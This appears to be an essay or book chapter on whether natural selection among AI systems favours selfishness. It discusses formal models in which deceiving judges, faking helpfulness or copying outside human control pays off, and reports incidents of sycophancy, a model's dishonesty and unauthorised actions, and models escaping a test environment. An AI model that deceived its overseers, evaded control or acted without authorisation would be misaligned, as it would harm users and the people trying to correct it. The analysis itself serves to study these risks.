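The arguments about selfish AI are mostly verbal, which makes it hard to check whether their conclusions follow from their premises. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution. He asked why Hendrycks had put the chance of doom above 80% without first building a model, since models are common in evolutionary biology and economics.

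Cowen wanted a model to reflect that, at least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include people's ability to offer AI systems something like an employment contract, which rewards good results when nobody can watch the work. If a system still did nothing useful, people would stop investing in it, which is itself a kind of selection.

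### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The simplest place to start is the Price equation, which gave the earlier example of rule-bending agents its numbers. The models of AI described below do not build on it, but it shows when selection is sure to raise average fitness. To derive the equation, divide a population into types. Let x be a type's share of the population, w the number of copies each member leaves, and z the value of some trait. After one round of copying, the type's share is xw/w̄, where w̄ is the average number of copies over the whole population. If its copies differ from their parents by Δz on average, the new mean of the trait is the sum of (xw/w̄)(z + Δz) over all types. Subtracting the old mean, z̄, leaves

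Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄]/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

where E is an average over the population before copying. The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of w and z, so this is the equation given earlier, with one term for selection and one for changes between parents and copies.

If the trait is fitness itself and copies are exact, the second term disappears. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so mean fitness rises by Var(w)/w̄. This is a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall.

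Suppose half of a population of 100 has fitness 2 and half has fitness 1. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean should rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. Counting copies gives the same result, since the fitter half leaves 100 and the other half leaves 50, for a new mean of (100 × 2 + 50 × 1)/150, or about 1.67. The next two rounds raise it to 1.80 and about 1.89. The mean approaches 2 but never exceeds it, because nothing in this calculation creates a fitter variant.

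Copying errors can cancel the gain from selection. Suppose half the population has fitness 2 and half has fitness 1, and errors give a quarter of the fitter type's copies a fitness of 1. Selection raises the fitter type's share from a half to two-thirds, but the errors reduce it to a half again, so mean fitness stays at 1.5 each generation.

Copying errors can make a type that produces more copies lose to one that produces fewer. A type that leaves two copies, of which only 40% work, shrinks by a fifth each generation, while a type that leaves 1.5 copies, of which 90% work, grows by 35%. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because it favors designs that small changes do little to harm, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

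### Programs that design their successors

Random mutation is a poor model of how AI systems change when they write their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead uses an endlessly branching tree of programs, where each program branches to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. No program appears twice on the tree, whereas DNA can mutate back to an earlier state.

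People control a program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they give to its successors, but not what the program designs. They might base that amount on how well the program does some other job, or on their own judgement of it.

Fisher's theorem does not apply here, because a successor may have little in common with its parent. Fitness need not rise. If the tree has only one branch and each program on it earns less computing power than its parent, fitness falls in every generation because there are no alternatives to select. Harris points out that a capable AI might design a worse successor because a temporarily worse design could be a necessary step towards a better one. In Avida, such a step occurred just before EQU evolved.

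A program's long-term success therefore depends on its descendants. Harris measures this success with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation in the long run. He calculates it by multiplying together the line's mean fitness in each of t generations, taking the t-th root, and letting t increase without limit.

For example, suppose program A has fitness 4, but all its descendants have fitness 1. Program B has fitness 1, but all its descendants have fitness 1.2. After one generation, A's line is four times as large as B's. After nine generations, B's line is larger, and it eventually makes up almost the whole population. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.2 for B. A company that judged the programs by their immediate results would choose A, even though B's line ends up larger.

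A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's line. It can be lower, and that loss is permanent. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has fitness 1 and each program is equally likely to design a slightly better or a slightly worse successor. The first change in fitness is 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Fitness approaches 2 only along the line that improves every time. A program that drops to 1/2 at the first step can never have a descendant with fitness above 1, so its line shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

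### How locked copies preserve progress

Harris looked for conditions under which fitness would reliably rise. One possible condition is that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth. If the fittest program the tree can reach has fitness 20 and η is 10%, the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least 2. But fitness can still fall far below its peak in some generations, and may go up and down forever.

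A stronger condition, "η-locking", requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can produce only copies of itself. Harris's main theorem is that under η-locking, if the tree has a highest reachable fitness, mean fitness converges to it and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 10 and η is 10%. The tree contains a program with fitness 9.8, whose locked copies multiply by 9.8 in every generation. The comparison group is every program except the locked ones with fitness above 9.5. Programs in this group with fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5. Unlocked programs above 9.5 lose at least a tenth of their successors to locking, so they multiply within the group by at most 9. The locked copies therefore gain at least 3% on the group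 in every generation and eventually vastly outnumber it. The same reasoning works for any threshold just below 10.

Locking resembles software companies' practice of keeping the old version of a program in case the new one is worse. When fitness has an upper limit, locked programs take over the population, so in the end nearly all the programs have stopped designing anything new.

The theorem fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can then be so successful that it outnumbers all earlier locked copies at once, while most of its own successors are useless. This can happen repeatedly, so a large share of the population may have zero fitness even as the mean climbs. Harris could not establish whether the mean can also fall back to low levels repeatedly.

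### What happens when allocation rewards deception

So far the model does not assume that fitness is good for people. If a program's average usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness, and no program can do unlimited harm, then usefulness converges along with fitness, to whatever level corresponds to the highest fitness. But convergence gives little protection if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because a few such programs may still appear.

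Harris then supposes that people allocate computing power by judging AI systems, and that a system can gain it by being useful or by deceiving its judges. A system's fitness is the sum of its scores for usefulness and deception. A system that scores 4 for usefulness and 3 for deception has a fitness of 7, so it beats an honest system that scores 6 for usefulness. If the two start out equally common, the deceptive system outnumbers the honest one by more than four to one after ten generations, and each copy of it does a third less useful work than a copy of the honest one.

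The theorem, however, leads to a different end point. Harris assumes that usefulness and deception evolve independently, so some line will eventually combine the usefulness of 6 with the deception of 3. Its fitness of 9 beats both. Under locking, and with limited fitness, the population converges on the most useful and most deceptive behaviour that the tree can reach. Users would find this hard to notice, because the systems really would be getting better at their work. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, usefulness and deception could not both reach their maximum, and the outcome would depend on how much usefulness was lost for each gain in deception.

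His remedy is to allocate computing power by automatically measuring how well a system performs a well-defined task, with no human judgement involved. Systems would then gain no extra copies by deceiving people. He accepts that they could still evolve to exploit flaws in the measurement. Ofria's test for fast copying, for example, was fully automatic but still favoured organisms that looked slow. The remedy is also hardest to apply where it matters most, because honesty and good judgement are much harder to score automatically than a program's speed.

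Harris calls his conclusions provisional. The programs in his model do not communicate, form alliances, or adjust their designs to what people or other programs do. They cannot merge or borrow code from one another, although AI developers constantly copy methods from their competitors.

### When selection favours helping people

Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated November 2026, the economist Andrew Lo and his MIT colleague Chaoyi Zhao conclude that dependence is not enough to secure this kindness. If helpful AI systems make people richer, and people spend the money on all AI systems alike, the unhelpful systems gain as much as the helpful ones without sacrificing anything to help.

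In this model, a lineage is a family of AI copies that share parameters or infrastructure. Each copy either helps people, which uses a fraction c of the resources it could have used to multiply, or acts only to replicate itself. The probability of helping is heritable. In each generation, a shock, such as a fault in the shared parameters, hits the whole lineage at once with probability p. People then restore some of the copies, and they may restore helpful ones more often than selfish ones.

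Suppose shocks happen in 5% of generations, and in a normal generation a selfish copy leaves two copies while a helpful one leaves 10% fewer. After a shock, people restore every helpful copy and no selfish ones.

| Share of copies that help | Growth factor, normal generation | Growth factor, shock | Long-run average growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | extinct at the first shock |
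| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.78 |
| All | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.75 |

The averages are geometric because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. Half-helpful lineages do best because they give up little growth in normal times and still survive shocks. Helping people works as insurance for the lineage, although no AI system in the model intends or understands this.

The main theorem gives the share of helping that selection favours. Let s be the accuracy with which people direct their support, so that a helpful copy receives it with probability s and a selfish copy with probability 1 − s. If people help only after shocks and an AI lineage cannot recover by itself, the favoured share is

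p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 100% if it is more than one. The first part is the value of the insurance. The second is the loss from mistakes, which give selfish copies the same protection free of charge.

With shocks in 2% of generations and a 10% cost of helping, the formula gives 20% at perfect accuracy and about 8% at 90% accuracy. Below about 85.5%, selection favours no helping at all, so people could be right five times out of six and still have no effect on what evolves.

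Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. If people also give extra resources to the systems they think are helpful, selection favours lineages that always help, provided that the reward multiplied by 2s − 1 is at least the cost of helping. At 90% accuracy (s = 0.9) and a 10% cost, the reward has to be worth at least 12.5% of a system's normal resources. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that selection favours helping a relative if the benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost.

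The insurance result depends heavily on copies in the same lineage deciding independently whether to help, but copies of one model may well all behave alike. Lo and Zhao also work out that case, in which mixing brings no benefit and selection favours either always helping or never helping. With the same 2% and 10%, their formula then requires an accuracy of about 99.4%.

The shocks are another weak point of the mathematical model. When a commercial AI system fails, its owner will probably restore it because customers pay for it, whether or not it is good for people in general. In the mathematical model, that would correspond to low targeting accuracy.

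### How the incentive to help can disappear

An AI lineage that can recover without people gains less from helping them. In the same example, once the lineage's own ability to restore its copies reaches about a fifth of people's, selection favours no helping, even when support is perfectly targeted. If the lineage can choose between helping people and building its own backups, selection favours whichever gives more recovery for the same sacrifice, and helping drops abruptly to zero once backups give more.

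Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies, and a lineage's own capacity per copy starts at 5% of people's. If the AI population grows slightly more than fourfold, people's capacity per copy shrinks by the same factor, and the ratio of the lineage's capacity to people's rises above the limit of about 20%.

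People may also stop distinguishing helpful systems from selfish ones, because checking takes effort and those who don't check get many of the same benefits. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people, in which careful people leave fewer descendants if everyone shares the benefits equally. The free-rider problem is real, but natural selection is an implausibly slow mechanism for it, since people can change their habits, or pay a regulator to do the checking, within a few years.

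Even if selection favours some helping, it may not favour enough for humanity to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that selfish activity lowers it, and that both effects grow stronger as the ratio of AI systems to people rises. If the benefit and harm per copy are equal and can grow without limit, human survival requires more than half of AI activity to be helpful. The 20% in the example is well below this, so an AI population that can outgrow humanity without human help would drive the human population towards zero. An AI population that relies on people to recover from shocks could not, because it would decline along with them.

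With no rewards in normal times and AI unable to restore itself, selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4% of 400,000 combinations of values drawn from ranges chosen as illustrative. With a reward worth a fifth of normal resources, the figure was 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges and do not estimate humanity's chance of survival.

### Why harsher penalties can backfire

People can also restrict the copying of systems they judge to be selfish. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under this penalty. Selfish systems do not try to avoid it. Compliant systems spend 10% on actually helping. A third type spends 15% on looking helpful, and a fourth spends 20% on copying itself outside human control; both avoid the penalty. People misjudge selfish and compliant systems one time in ten. The table shows the growth of each type relative to a selfish system that faces no penalty.

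| Copies lost by systems judged selfish | Selfish | Compliant | Looks helpful | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliant systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Selfishness is still an advantage under a weaker penalty. A stronger one hurts the compliant systems that the judges punish by mistake, while the pretenders lose nothing.

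More accurate judging works in some cases where harsher punishment does not. If the judges were wrong only one time in a hundred, the same formulas imply that selection would favour compliance at any penalty above about 10%. But if looking helpful took less effort than helping, no penalty would be enough. These results support Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect control can select for evasion, but they also show conditions under which it works.

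The effects of control may fade after it ends. Suppose people then treat all systems alike, helpful systems reproduce 5% less than selfish ones in each AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of always-helpful to selfish systems would fall by about 92% in one human generation. The change can be much slower if people still favour helpful systems somewhat. In three such simulated cases, approaching the new balance typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. AI systems could therefore look well behaved for centuries while selection slowly made them less helpful.

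### Faster search and the wrong target

In these comparisons, selection only sorts behaviours that already exist. In another November 2026 draft, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao ask how much faster a population adapts if its members can also learn or search for improvements.

They use a simple world with two possible states. Each member of a lineage chooses one of two actions, and only those whose action suits the state of the world reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing an action equals the probability that the action succeeds. If that probability is p and the actual share is f, the growth lost in each generation is

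p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the probability changes from 40% to 60%, and one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. Lineages that stay at 40% then lose about 8% of their growth per generation. Lo and Zhao simulated how long the whole population would take to eliminate 99% of its loss.

| Kind of change | What happens in each generation | Average number of generations |
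|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The rare, better lineage outgrows the other | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closes 10% of its gap, and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | It also tries a change that closes up to half of the gap before learning | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | It tries ten such changes and keeps the best | 3.9 |

"Lamarckian" refers to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life. Natural selection continues in every row. Darwinian change is slow mainly because the better lineage starts so rare, and making it ten times rarer would add about 28 generations. Learning largely avoids this delay because the other lineage improves without having to be replaced.

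By the main theorem, this ranking also holds for long-run speed if learning closes a large enough part of the gap in each generation, which in this example means more than 7.8%. If learning is slower than that, Darwinian change is faster in the long run, because slow learners improve just enough to avoid being driven out by the better lineage and they hold back the average.

Lo and Zhao assume that every change an agent tries goes in the right direction, so their results show how much directed variation would help if it were that reliable, but are not evidence that it is. Their Darwinian population also has no mutation, so it could never adapt if the better lineage were absent at the start. The table counts generations, but a generation with ten experiments may take longer or cost more than one with none.

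In the model's next case, the agent's evaluator has the wrong target. For example, it treats 55% as the best share when the right answer is 60%. The agent approaches 55% as quickly as it would have approached 60%, and its measured performance keeps improving. Trying more variants only gets it to 55% sooner. Its real loss never falls to zero, because search and learning both rely on the faulty evaluator.

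Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because reproduction depends on what actually works. The lineage at 60% slowly outgrows the one at 55%, but its advantage is only about half a percent per generation, so the remaining loss takes about 68 generations to halve. Selection corrects larger errors faster, and those are also easier to detect. If the evaluator had aimed at 50% instead of 55%, the loss would halve every 17 generations.

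This correction should not reassure developers much. In this model, it favours whatever behaviour leaves the most copies, and it works only if a lineage with that behaviour has survived. If that behaviour is deceiving people, as in Harris's example, selection on real results will favour deception even when the developers' own test does not.

### Who controls reproduction in the models

The models lead to different conclusions largely because they give people different amounts of control over copying.

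| Model | What decides how many copies a system leaves | Where new behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | People allocate all the computing power | Programs design their successors |
| Lo and Zhao, on coexistence | AI systems finance their own copies, while people restore, reward or penalise them | Mostly none, since selection sorts existing types |
| Lo and Zhao, on adaptation | Success in the environment | Learning and search, except in the Darwinian case |

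On this evidence, Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions alone do not make AI selfish. Selection can favour helpful or selfish systems, depending on which behaviour leads to more copies. But human control over copying isn't enough to make AI safe. In Harris's model, people control every allocation of computing power and still end up with deceptive systems, because they reward what looks useful to them. Hendrycks's claim that selection favours deception therefore holds when deceiving people gains a system more copies than it loses.

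The models also partly meet Cowen's request. They include people who reproduce the AI systems that please them, and show that this protects people only to the extent that pleasing them is a reliable sign of helping them. The targeted rewards in the coexistence model are a simple form of payment for results. None of the models includes a full contract, in which an AI system weighs the terms and decides how hard to work.

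All three papers are theoretical, and none fits its model to data from real AI lineages. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. To apply them, researchers would need to know how many copies an AI system loses by behaving helpfully, how accurately people reward helpful behaviour, and how often whole lineages fail together. For the last of these, Lo and Zhao know of no record of events that matches their model's definition of a failure.

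## Observation: selection acting on AI systems in use

Developers publish AI models on the website Hugging Face for other people to download and modify. A modified model's page often names the model it came from, so researchers can draw family trees of the models.

### Family trees of published models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. It concentrates on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations, but most branches of a tree can be much shorter. In one family of 147 models, the original, made by IBM, had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own.

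Laufer and colleagues measured how alike two models were by comparing their metadata, a short record of each model's task, languages, licence and other properties. The score depended on how many terms two records shared, with rarer terms counting for more. The record is more like a label than the DNA they treat it as, because it describes the model but doesn't determine its behaviour.

Models from the same family had more similar records than models picked at random, so traits do pass from parent to descendant. But siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more alike on average than a parent and its child, which is the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. Suppose a record has 100 entries and ten of them change at random in each child. A child then differs from its parent in ten entries and from its sibling in about 19, because the siblings' changes rarely coincide.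 If eight of the ten changes are instead the same in every child and only two are random, a child still differs from its parent in ten entries but from its sibling in only about four.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and directed. Part of the effect may come from the measure, because fine-tuned siblings share a metadata tag naming their parent, and the parent lacks that tag. But the same general pattern appeared when they compared model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models.

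Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. The licence changed in 15% of parent-child links. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched these changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. If the changes had been random, no order could have matched much more than half. Developers tended to replace restrictive licences with permissive ones. They also listed fewer languages for descendants, usually keeping English. Descendants' model cards were about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of descendants had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

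Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But the trends are changes between parents and their copies, which the Price equation separates from selection, so they do not by themselves show that models with a given trait leave more descendants than others. The models clearly meet Lewontin's conditions of variation and inheritance. They probably also meet his third condition, that some variants leave more descendants than others, since developers have reason to build on the most capable models, but the study does not measure this. People controlled all the copying, but no single person or company controlled all of it.

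The licence results weaken the case for regulating AI by tracking lineages, because developers can copy a model's parameters exactly and still drop the rules that came with them. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include a copy of the agreement. When developers change this licence, they most often choose one with no such requirement. If every licence had an independent 15% chance of changing in each generation, only about a fifth of lineages would keep the original one for ten generations.

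### How users selected for flattery

Nobody outside OpenAI can copy the models that run ChatGPT, but users influence how those models behave. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

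OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But OpenAI had also given the new version to a sample of users, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that their favourable ratings persuaded the company to release it.

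This case meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, at least briefly. Some answers were more flattering than others, users' ratings helped determine which kinds the training reinforced, and the next version inherited the result. The selection for flattery was also blind, because users meant to reward good answers and OpenAI did not set out to make a flattering model. It is a real example of the process described earlier with AI companions, in which many deliberate choices produce an unintended result.

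The outcome still supports Boudry and Friederich's view of domestication, because OpenAI controlled every copy and could reverse the change within days. The flattery was also unusually easy to notice. Willison (2025) notes that GPT-4o had received five major updates since launch. If a trait grew slightly with each update, people who compared each version only with the previous one might never see a reason to object.

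OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The change should penalise flattery that people soon tire of, but it is less clear that it would penalise a model that people become attached to.

GPT-4o was such a model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after they protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), was that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. If the figure counts non-paying users, who could not choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among those who could.

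The #keep4o campaign (2026) called the retirement of GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust". One user quoted in TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) mourned the model, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people trying to recreate it.

Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. This is a mild case of what Hendrycks predicted, that people will keep an AI longer if it is hard to give up. The model did not need to plan or want to survive. But OpenAI eventually retired the model, against the wishes of its most attached users. The attempts to recreate GPT-4o could let its personality outlast it, though that would depend on other people adopting the imitations.

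### Personas that spread through prompts

Around the beginning of April 2025, some ChatGPT users began reporting that their AI had "awakened". According to Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), in many such cases the chatbot took on a lasting persona, the user often came to regard it as a lover or friend, and the two began a project together. Many of these projects produced "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez traced almost all the personas to ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, but found that users fairly often moved them to other models, in many cases at the chatbot's suggestion. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, users also published seeds they had found online.

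If this account is right, the text is what reproduces, and any suitable model can run it. A seed needs a person to post it, much as the parasites in Tierra, which had no copying routine of their own, needed a neighbour's. OpenAI could change its model but could not control who copied the text.

*Persona Parasitology* uses what biologists know about parasites to make predictions about these personas. It distinguishes a persona's aims from the fitness of the pattern it belongs to. A persona might express a sincere wish for peaceful cooperation and still be part of a pattern that spreads by exploiting people, because how far a seed spreads depends on how much people repost it, whatever the persona says it wants.

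The evidence for selection here is weak. Lopez relied largely on users' public posts, and people who post about a persona are the ones most likely to spread it. Personas would therefore look contagious in this sample even if nearly everyone who met one soon lost interest. We cannot tell from it how many users tried a seed or how many of them passed it on. The link to GPT-4o is circumstantial, and the flattering update cannot have started the trend because it came about three weeks after the first reports.

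Seeds vary, and anyone can copy a text exactly, so Lewontin's first two conditions plausibly hold. The third requires some seeds to spread further because of their content. One commenter on Lopez's essay argued that an explanation of the spread must include the choices people make after reading a seed, or it cannot predict which seeds will succeed. Lopez replied that the essay deliberately avoids treating every such persona as a parasite. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response, rejects two of the essay's claims but considers its collection of cases valuable.

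To test whether seeds evolve, researchers could follow individual seeds and count how often people repost each version. If certain wordings consistently got more reposts, and edited copies kept them, the seeds would be evolving. If a seed's reach depended only on how many followers its author had, people would be copying the text without selecting for anything in it.

### Competition among AI companies

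OpenAI could withdraw a model that flattered users because it lost little by doing so, but a developer would lose much more by pausing work on more capable models while its rivals continued.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

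Anthropic used foresight in this decision, but in a way that favoured competition. It changed its policy without waiting to lose its customers to a less cautious company.

OpenAI's decisions later that year point the other way. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks after its models attacked another company's systems in July. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened its security and blocked internet access.

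That September OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI acted like a breeder who refuses to breed from an animal with an unwanted trait. But repeatedly rejecting models caught being dishonest may produce honest models or, as in Ofria's experiment, ones that pass the tests and keep the unwanted trait.

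Two months later Anthropic slowed down as well. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the first stage of training its next one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

| Decision in 2026 | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
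| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | 2 weeks | The July attack |
| OpenAI suspends training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | A model's access to the internet |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Nearly 2 months until the next Astra model | Dishonesty and unauthorised actions in tests |
| Anthropic postpones training its next model (November) | At least 6 weeks | A higher safety standard |

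OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also described his company's delays as costly. OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the existing Astra model on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a general index of ability. The new Astra scored 62 on that index, compared with 60 for Google's model and 65 for Anthropic's. Those rivals might have overtaken OpenAI anyway, but OpenAI evidently remained competitive despite the delay.

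The delay also left the direction of development unchanged. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given as one reason for continuing the urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

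Anthropic's delay is better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pauses, because it did not follow an accident. It also came nine months after the company dropped its pledge, which shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with research on future models. This directly slows recursive self-improvement, but only by two weeks per model.

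But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He asked for laws that would bind his competitors too. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead.

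How far a developer falls behind during a delay also depends on how fast AI is improving. Over a six-week pause, a rival that kept working would make its models about 1.27 times as capable if ability doubled every four months, and 2.6 times as capable if it doubled every month. Voluntary pauses are therefore much easier to sustain in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares initially rose on news of the pause. This is weak evidence that markets reward caution, since share prices move for many reasons and the company had been listed for less than two weeks. It had also just raised $81 billion, and a company short of money might not be able to afford a six-week pause.

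These examples show companies reacting to actual or expected competition, but not selection among companies. None of the companies failed through caution or survived through recklessness. So far, foresight has overridden competitive pressure for days or weeks at a time. There is no example yet of a leading company giving up its position to avoid a danger.

### Self-copying and unauthorised action

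In all these cases, people did the copying or ran the company that did. An ecosystem scenario would need AI systems that reproduce without permission. In controlled tests, some models have been able to replicate themselves. This makes the scenario more plausible, but for natural selection to begin, the copies would also have to persist and meet Lewontin's conditions.

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a controlled test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. The incident is evidence that developers can lose control of an AI system, but not that such a system has evolved in the wild, because it involved no known inheritance over generations. AI can evidently cause serious trouble without the Darwinian process that Müller and colleagues fear.

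The behaviour could still be inherited, even though none of the original models copied itself. If it resulted from how OpenAI trained them, and the company trains later models in the same way, those models may have the same tendency. In that case the developer controls the inheritance and can end it by changing the training.

### The comparison with computer viruses

Computer viruses are the best existing example of software that spreads against people's wishes. Defenders have contained them but not eradicated them, though Boudry finds their history reassuring. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers after it appeared in 2008, although Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw it used. It was still turning up more than ten years later on machines whose owners had not installed the fix.

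Containment differs from eradication because an outbreak can shrink without the threat disappearing. Suppose each infected computer infects 0.8 others on average before someone cleans it. An outbreak that starts with 10,000 computers will reach about 50,000 in total and then die out. But a few neglected machines may stay infected for years, and somebody can release a new version that existing defences do not recognise. Defenders then have to bring the average below one again.

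Computer viruses meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection only partly through their own activity. They copy themselves, and the copies inherit their code almost perfectly. Some alter their code to avoid detection, but this mostly changes their appearance. New abilities usually come from human programmers, as when Conficker's makers released several improved versions. Because viruses reproduce without human control but depend on people for most of their useful variation, their history is good evidence about uncontrolled copying but much weaker evidence about uncontrolled evolution.

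An AI system that copied itself might not have this limitation, since it might be able to design its own next version. It could then respond to a new defence without waiting for a human author, and defenders would have less time to adapt.

In other ways AI should be easier to contain than a computer virus. A virus can fit in a small file and run unnoticed on an old office computer, while a large AI model needs expensive hardware and a lot of electricity. Far fewer machines could host it, and their owners would have a strong reason to watch for unauthorized use. This protection will weaken if smaller models become capable enough, or if powerful hardware becomes common.

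Defenders will have AI as well. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That could keep the average number of new copies each copy makes below one, even if the attackers improve quickly. Containment would then depend on AI systems that their developers must also keep under control.

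## Whether a superintelligent power could stop evolution

Security software controls computer viruses only while somebody maintains it. A civilisation that wanted to end selection among its own members would need controls that lasted for thousands or millions of years. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a civilisation would have good reason to end this selection, and that only one kind of political order could do so.

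### How voluntary choices could remove what people value

Bostrom imagines a time when minds run on computers and can alter themselves. A mind that needs to do its accounts or assess a business partner could hand the task to a standard program, which would usually do it better. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but a mind that has replaced most of its parts may no longer be conscious. If it earns more than its rivals, it can pay for more copies of itself. The economy might eventually become rich and complex but contain nobody who experiences anything.

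In his second scenario, the minds stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Human play, humour and art may have spread partly because they let people show off their abilities. Minds that could prove their abilities with less effort, perhaps by passing a certified test, would gain nothing from such displays, and those that gave them up would have more time to work.

Suppose pure workers leave 1.10 copies each per generation, while minds that spend some of their income on pleasure leave 1.05. If the two kinds start out equally common, the workers outnumber the others by about 105 to 1 after 100 generations, without either kind harming the other.

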